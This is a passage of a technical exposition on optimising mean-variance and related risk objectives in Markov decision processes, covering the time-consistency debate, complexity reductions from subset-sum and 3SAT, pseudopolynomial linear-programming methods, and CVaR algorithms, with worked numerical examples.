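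An action in this new process is a complete rule that assigns an ordinary action to every possible situation. Given the current distribution and the rule, one can calculate the next distribution exactly, so the new process involves no chance. At the end, the agent receives the mean of the final distribution minus λ times its variance. Write μ for a distribution, φ for a rule and T(μ, φ) for the next distribution. The best achievable score Jₙ(μ) then satisfies

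Jₙ(μ) = max over φ of Jₙ₊₁(T(μ, φ)).

The two-step example shows why this works. After the agent plays, the state is "accumulated reward 0 or 1, equally likely". The agent then picks one of four rules: take 0 in both cases, take 1 in both, offset or amplify. With λ = 8, their scores are −1.5, −0.5, 1 and −7, so it picks "offset". At the first step, playing is therefore worth 1 and stopping 0. If the agent re-solves after playing, its state is the same distribution, so it picks "offset" again.

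This state keeps the branch that did not occur, which is what the adequate update required. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz suggest picturing a large population of investors, all following the same rule. In the portfolio problem, the best rule depends on the population only through its average wealth. The amount that each investor puts into risky assets is proportional to

average wealth + (an amount that depends only on the time) − own wealth.

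If everyone starts with the same wealth, this produces exactly the same actions and the same score as pre-commitment.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz conclude that the optimal plan can count as time-consistent and that time consistency is a question of information. This is correct for a planner who manages the whole population, but a single investor who sees that its own wealth is 7, and re-solves with a distribution concentrated on 7, will still abandon the plan. The larger state describes an agent that keeps evaluating its actions as part of the original plan, and does not remove the single investor's temptation to abandon it.

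The construction's final payment is a reward, but it does not contradict the result that no expected reward expresses mean-variance, because the payment depends on the distribution over runs, which no single run determines. With λ = 1, for example, the safe option and the gamble on 0 or 2 both score 0. If one coin toss chooses between them for the whole population, the score is 0 whichever way the coin lands. If every member tosses its own coin, which is the case the impossibility result concerns, the population has the distribution of the mixture and scores −0.25.

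Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that the method works beyond mean-variance, for any objective that adds an expected total and a function G of another expected value, such as the squared mean. If G is linear, the best score is an average over the situations in the distribution, and one can choose the best action in each situation separately, as in the usual Bellman equation. If G is not linear, the best action in one situation depends on the actions in the others, so one has to choose the whole rule at once.

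This requires a lot of computation. With 100 combinations of state and accumulated reward, the new state consists of 99 free, continuous probabilities. With two actions in each combination, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic rules to compare at every step. Xia and Yu call the approach computationally intractable for this reason. The problem is easier if shocks and initial wealth are normally distributed and the rules are linear, because wealth then stays normal and its mean and variance are a sufficient state.

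## How hard the optimisation is

A mean-variance problem can be very hard to solve even when its description is short. Methods that track the accumulated reward need a table with an entry for every possible total, and the number of totals can double at every step. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether some policy has mean at least m and variance at most v is NP-hard, so a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the difficulty.

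An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time is polynomial in the length of its input, meaning the number of digits needed to write the problem down. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. Researchers usually show that a problem is NP-hard by *reduction*, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one.

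### Balancing a sum

Mannor and Tsitsiklis start from a version of the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. They build a decision process from the numbers r₁, …, rₙ. The agent has no choice and gets no reward at the first step, and the run ends there with probability 1/2. Otherwise the agent passes through n states in order and chooses a reward of rᵢ or −rᵢ at the i-th state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis ask whether some policy gives a total reward with zero variance.

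Half of all runs return 0, so the variance is zero only if the other half return 0 too. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3 this is possible, since 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. With 1, 2 and 4 the possible totals are ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±7, so the lowest variance the agent can achieve is 0.25, with a total of 1 or −1. A policy with zero variance therefore exists exactly when plus and minus signs can be chosen to make the numbers sum to zero.

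Without the early exit, the problem would be trivial, because any fixed sequence of choices would give the same total in every run. The exit forces that total to be 0.

Extra memory doesn't help in this process, since nothing random happens after the first step. Choosing actions at random doesn't help either, because every resulting set of choices would have to balance the sum. The question is therefore NP-hard for all six classes of policy.

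### The penalised form

The paper by Mannor and Tsitsiklis deals with bounds on the mean and variance, not with a penalty. The same process also shows that the penalised form is hard, by an argument that is not in their paper. If the agent's choices add up to w, its return is w or 0 with equal probability, and its score is

w/2 − λw²/4 = (w/4)(2 − λw).

When λ is above 2, this is negative for every whole number w except 0. The best score is therefore 0 if the numbers can be balanced and negative if they can't. With λ = 3, the best score is 0 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and −0.25 for 1, 2 and 4. Randomising cannot raise the best score, because a mixture never scores higher than the best of the choices it mixes.

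For a smaller positive λ, one can first multiply all the numbers by a constant c such that λc > 2, so the penalised problem is NP-hard for every fixed λ > 0.

### Hard to optimise and impossible to express

This hardness is separate from the fact that no reward expresses the objective, since a reward can express the objective of minimising E[W²], which is also NP-hard. E[W²] is an expected utility, so a reward expresses it once the state includes the accumulated reward. In the process above, E[W²] = w²/2, which reaches 0 exactly when the numbers can be balanced, so minimising it is NP-hard.

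The optimisation is hard because the accumulated reward can take so many different values. With the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every sequence of choices leads to a different total. Sixty such numbers take fewer than 600 digits to write down, but the backward recursion would need a table with more than 10¹⁸ entries for the last step alone.

Searching over a target doesn't avoid this, because each inner problem is already hard. With a target of 0 and λ above 1, the best inner value in this process is 0 if the numbers can be balanced, and negative otherwise. So a single round of Xia and Yu's alternating algorithm can be as hard as subset-sum.

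An objective that no reward expresses can also be easy. Suppose the agent wants the highest possible mean and, among the policies that reach it, the lowest variance. In general no reward expresses this ranking, because giving the mean absolute priority violates continuity. Yet Piribauer and colleagues find an optimal policy in polynomial time whenever the highest mean is finite:

1. Compute the highest expected further reward μ(s) from every state s.
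2. Discard every action that cannot achieve it.
3. Choose among the remaining actions to minimise the expected total of the costs (r + μ(s′) − μ(s))², where r is the reward on the move from s to s′.

After the second step, all remaining policies have the same mean from every state. In this special case, the variance behaves like an ordinary expected cost, as Xia found for discounted returns. The agent doesn't need to track the accumulated reward, so large numbers don't make the problem harder.

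### Chance events between the choices

In the subset-sum process, all the randomness comes before the agent's first choice. Usually chance events and choices alternate, and the agent has to respond to each event. In 2015, Christoph Haase and Stefan Kiefer asked whether an agent in this situation can guarantee a total of exactly k. In the two-step example it can for k = 1, because "offset" makes up for the first reward, whatever it was.

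They proved that the question is PSPACE-hard for processes that never return to an earlier state, and EXPTIME-hard when runs have no time limit. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, some of which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Piribauer and colleagues extended these results to the penalised form, again by adding an early exit. With probability 1/2 the new process gives a reward of k immediately and ends, and otherwise it runs the original process. If λ is large enough, some policy scores at least k if and only if the agent can guarantee k in the original process. The penalised problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm when runs have no time limit, even if P = NP.

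Haase and Kiefer's result also corrects a detail in Mannor and Tsitsiklis, who call the zero-variance problem NP-complete. Their reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard, but not that it belongs to NP, which NP-completeness also requires. Adding the early exit turns guaranteeing k into a zero-variance problem, so the zero-variance problem is PSPACE-hard too and probably lies outside NP. The likely reason is that a policy that responds to every chance event may need a table with exponentially many entries, so it doesn't provide a short proof.

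For non-negative rewards and no time limit, Piribauer and colleagues give an algorithm that needs exponential memory. It relies on their bound on the accumulated reward. Once the accumulated reward passes this bound, an optimal agent keeps its further reward as low as possible. The bound is easy to compute, but it is at least nW/εⁿ, where n is the number of states, W the largest reward and ε the smallest transition probability. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is at least 10¹².

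The agent may start refusing rewards much earlier. In one example, the agent first collects a random amount, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. It can then take one more unit. With λ = 1, the best rule of the form "take it if the total is below a threshold" uses a threshold of 2 and scores 0.5625, compared with 0 for always taking the unit and −1 for never taking it.

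Whether the variance-penalised problem can be solved in exponential time remains open. For conditional expectations, where the agent maximises its average reward over the runs that reach certain states, the same approach leads to linear inequalities. These problems can be solved in exponential time, and *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) lists them as PSPACE-hard. With a variance penalty the inequalities are quadratic, which Piribauer and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is fundamentally harder.

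Their bound also fails when rewards can be both positive and negative. For conditional expectations, allowing both signs makes the problem at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide that in all cases, or whether the variance-penalised problem is equally hard.

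### Why memoryless policies are harder to find

Restricting the search to memoryless policies makes the problem harder in one respect. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it becomes *strongly* NP-hard, which means that it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small.

The reduction starts from 3SAT, a problem in logic. An input consists of clauses such as "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅", each with three parts, and every part is a variable or its negation. The question is whether one can make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. The corresponding process has three steps:

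1. The run ends at once with a return of 0, or moves to one of the clauses. All these outcomes are equally likely.
2. The agent picks one part of the clause and moves to a state for the variable in it. The reward is 1 if the variable appears as it is and −1 if it is negated.
3. In the variable's state, the agent takes a last reward of 1 or −1.

Because of the early exit, zero variance again requires a total of 0 in every run. A memoryless agent must behave the same way in a variable's state whichever clause it came from. A last reward of −1 means the variable is true, and a last reward of 1 means it is false. The two rewards cancel exactly when the part the agent picked is true. So a memoryless policy with zero variance exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together.

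An agent that tracks its accumulated reward arrives in the variable's state with 1 or −1 and simply chooses the opposite reward. A memoryless agent can't always do as well. For example, with three variables and the eight clauses that contain every combination of negated and plain variables, any choice of true and false violates one clause. A memoryless agent therefore cannot get its variance below 32/81, or about 0.40, while the agent that tracks its accumulated reward gets a variance of 0 without any search.

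Every reward in this construction is −1, 0 or 1, so the difficulty cannot come from large numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis see no reason to consider memoryless policies further, because these policies perform worse and appear harder to compute.

### Linear programming when rewards are whole numbers

If an agent tracks its accumulated reward and may randomise, small whole-number rewards make the problem much easier. Let K be the largest absolute value of a reward. Over T steps, the accumulated reward is a whole number between −KT and KT, so it can take at most 2KT + 1 values in each state. With 100 states, 50 steps and rewards up to 10, there are about 100,000 combinations of state and accumulated reward.

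Mannor and Tsitsiklis use one variable for each time, combination and action, namely the probability that the agent is there at that time and takes that action. These probabilities cannot be negative, and the probability of arriving in a combination must equal the total probability of the actions taken there. These conditions are linear, and so are the formulas for the two moments:

E[W] = Σ w P(final total is w) and

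E[W²] = Σ w² P(final total is w).

The constraints E[W] = m and E[W²] ≤ v + m² fix the mean at m and limit the variance to at most v. Adding them gives a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in its size. That size grows with K rather than with the number of digits in K, so the method runs in pseudopolynomial time.

The possible pairs of E[W] and E[W²] form a convex polygon. For the two-step example, its corners are:

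| Plan | E[W] | E[W²] |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Offset | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Amplify | 1 | 2 |

"Always 0", with moments 0.5 and 0.5, lies halfway between "stop" and "offset", because a fair coin toss between those two plans also returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The possible pairs of mean and variance do not form a convex set, because the variance is E[W²] minus the squared mean. With a variance of at most 0.1, the mean in the example can only lie between 0 and about 0.113 or between about 0.887 and 1.113.

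Because of that gap, the linear program does not answer the original question, which asks for a mean of *at least* m. A program that tests exact means one at a time may find no solution at 0.5 and still miss one at 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no pseudopolynomial algorithm that answers the original question exactly, or even the simpler question of whether any policy has a variance of at most v, except when v = 0.

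Maximising the variance, by contrast, is easy. The variance, E[W²] − (E[W])², is a concave function of the two moments, so any local maximum on a polygon is also a global one. A pseudopolynomial algorithm can therefore find the maximum.

### Testing for zero variance

For v = 0, the agent must be able to guarantee a total reward of exactly k, for some whole number k between −KT and KT. Whether it can do so depends on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis can treat the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcome of every chance event. At the end of the game, a combination of state and accumulated reward is winning if the accumulated reward is k. They then work backwards, counting an earlier combination as winning if the agent has an action whose every possible outcome leads to a winning combination.

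In the two-step example with k = 1, the agent can win from the second state whether its accumulated reward is 0 or 1, since it can add 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Playing is therefore a winning first move. With k = 2, it cannot win from an accumulated reward of 0, and with k = 0, it can win only by stopping. The highest return it can guarantee is 1.

### Approximating the best trade-off

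For other variance bounds, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that approximates v*(m), the lowest variance of any policy with mean at least m. It divides the range of means into short intervals of length δ. For each interval, it finds the smallest E[W²] by linear programming and subtracts the square of the interval's upper end. The estimate v̂(m) is the lowest result among the intervals from m upwards.

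In the two-step example, the lowest variance for a mean of at least 1.1 is 0.09. If the means are divided into intervals of length 0.01, the smallest E[W²] for a mean between 1.10 and 1.11 is 1.3, and subtracting 1.11² gives a variance estimate of about 0.068. Covering all means from −2 to 2 requires about 400 linear programs.

The algorithm guarantees that

v*(m − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(m) ≤ v*(m + ν) + ε

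for any positive ε and ν that the user chooses. The running time is polynomial in K, the number of steps, states and actions, 1/ε and 1/ν. The estimate is thus close to the right variance for a slightly different mean, which is weaker than being close for the requested mean. Mannor and Tsitsiklis name jumps in v* as an obstacle to the stronger guarantee. In the example, a mean of 1.5 is possible with variance 0.25, and no policy at all has a higher mean.

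The best achievable mean can also jump as the variance bound changes, so a tiny error in the bound can change the answer by a large amount. Suppose the agent can randomise between a guaranteed return of 0 and a gamble that returns 1 or 2 with equal probability. The gamble has variance 0.25. If the bound is slightly below 0.25, the agent can take the gamble in only about one run in nine, and its mean return is about 0.17. If the bound is exactly 0.25, it can always gamble, and its mean return is 1.5.

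The penalised form has no such jumps, since a small change in a policy's mean or variance changes its score only slightly. The grid described earlier needs about KT√(λ/ε) targets for an error of at most ε, and each target takes one backward recursion. With whole-number rewards, one can therefore approximate the best penalised score to any chosen accuracy in pseudopolynomial time.

If the rewards are not whole numbers, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In that case, Mannor and Tsitsiklis round every reward down to a multiple of some small δ, which changes E[W] and E[W²] by at most 2KT²δ. The agent no longer sees the part that was rounded off, but that part has no effect on later events. The agent could only have used it to randomise its actions, which it can already do.

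Rounding keeps the problem manageable, but it can still be large. With ten steps and rewards up to 10, this bound requires δ = 0.0005 to keep the error in E[W²] below 1, and the total can then take about 400,000 different values.

The agent can also work backwards, storing a polygon of moments for each combination of state and accumulated reward, instead of solving one large linear program. In the two-step example, an accumulated reward of 0 leads to the moments (0, 0) or (1, 1), and an accumulated reward of 1 leads to (1, 1) or (2, 4). Averaging every point on the segment joining the first pair with every point on the segment joining the second gives a parallelogram. Its corners, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1.5, 2.5) and (1, 2), are the moments of the four plans that begin by playing.

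The polygon keeps all the pairs of moments that might still be useful, whereas ordinary dynamic programming keeps only the continuation with the best score. The polygon can have very many corners, so the exact method may take exponential time. However, Mannor and Tsitsiklis expect a version with simplified polygons to be faster in practice than their linear programs.

### Trying every budget for CVaR

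When rewards are whole numbers, the best CVaR budget can be found exactly by trying every whole number from −KT to KT.

One backward pass covers all of these budgets. The final utility depends only on the remaining budget, so the same table of best values for each state and remaining budget works for every starting budget. The agent then picks the b that maximises b plus the table's value for the start state with budget b.

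For mean-variance, targets that differ by a whole number can share a table in the same way. But the right target can have a fractional part that depends on the probabilities. If each of ten chance events has probability 1/3, a policy's mean can be a fraction with denominator 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The number of possible fractional parts grows exponentially with the number of steps, so an algorithm that tries them all is not pseudopolynomial.

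The CVaR method also works without a time limit. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, prove that the best CVaR can be computed in pseudopolynomial time if all rewards are non-negative. Their algorithm also tracks the accumulated reward only up to a bound, but a CVaR agent's choices past that bound don't affect its CVaR, because runs that pass it are certain to lie outside the worst fraction α.

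Their algorithm builds on *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018), which studied objectives such as a single payment at the end of the run. In that case there is no accumulated total to track, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer found that adding a CVaR constraint does not make the problem harder. With several kinds of reward at once, the problem becomes NP-hard.

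### Large numbers make CVaR hard even for a fixed policy

CVaR is not necessarily the easier objective. Suppose an agent makes no choices, and the process adds each of the numbers 1, 2 and 4 to its return independently with probability 1/2. The variance is (1 + 4 + 16)/4 = 5.25, a sum with one term for each number, however large the numbers are. Finding the probability that the return exceeds 5 requires counting the combinations that sum to more than 5, and 2 of the 8 do. With sixty large numbers there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and no efficient general method is known for counting those that exceed a given threshold.

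Problems of this kind are *PP-hard*. PP is the class of problems where the answer is "yes" if at least half of the possible runs of a randomised program accept. It contains NP, so a PP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) start from the known result that it is PP-hard to decide whether a total exceeds a given number with probability at least 1/2. They prove the same for the expected return minus a multiple of the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold b, even in processes without choices or loops.

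The hardness carries over to CVaR by one more use of the early exit, a step that is not in their paper. Add a first step that ends the run with a payment of b half of the time. At α = 1/2, the CVaR of the new process is

b − E[(b − W)₊],

where W is the return of the original process. Anyone who could compute CVaR quickly could therefore compute the expected shortfall quickly too.

For a fixed memoryless policy and rewards with many digits, the variance is easy to compute and CVaR is hard. When the rewards are small whole numbers and the task is to find the best policy, an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm is known for CVaR but not for mean-variance.

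### Other penalties for spread

Baier and colleagues were looking for a replacement for the variance, because they object to an agent that keeps its later rewards low after a good start. They compared several penalties for processes with non-negative rewards and no time limit:

| What the agent penalises | After a very good start | Can the agent need a coin? | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
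| Variance | Minimises further reward | No | EXPTIME-hard, exponential memory is enough |
| Squared shortfall below the mean | May have to minimise it | Yes | Not studied |
| Absolute distance from the mean, λ ≤ 1/2 | Maximises it | Yes | Quadratic program of exponential size |
| Absolute distance from the mean, λ > 1/2 | May have to minimise it | Yes | Not studied |
| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | Maximises it | No | Pseudopolynomial time |

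The second row surprised them because this penalty ignores every return above the mean. A better result in a good run still increases the penalty, because it raises the mean and the bad runs then fall further short of it. Suppose an agent gets 0 half the time and 10 the other half, and can raise the 10 to 11. The mean rises from 5 to 5.5, and the average squared shortfall rises from 12.5 to about 15.1. An agent with λ above about 0.19 rejects the increase.

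A fixed threshold avoids this because it does not change when the agent does well. The objective is then the expectation of a utility that never falls as the return rises, and a single backward recursion over states and accumulated rewards can optimise it.
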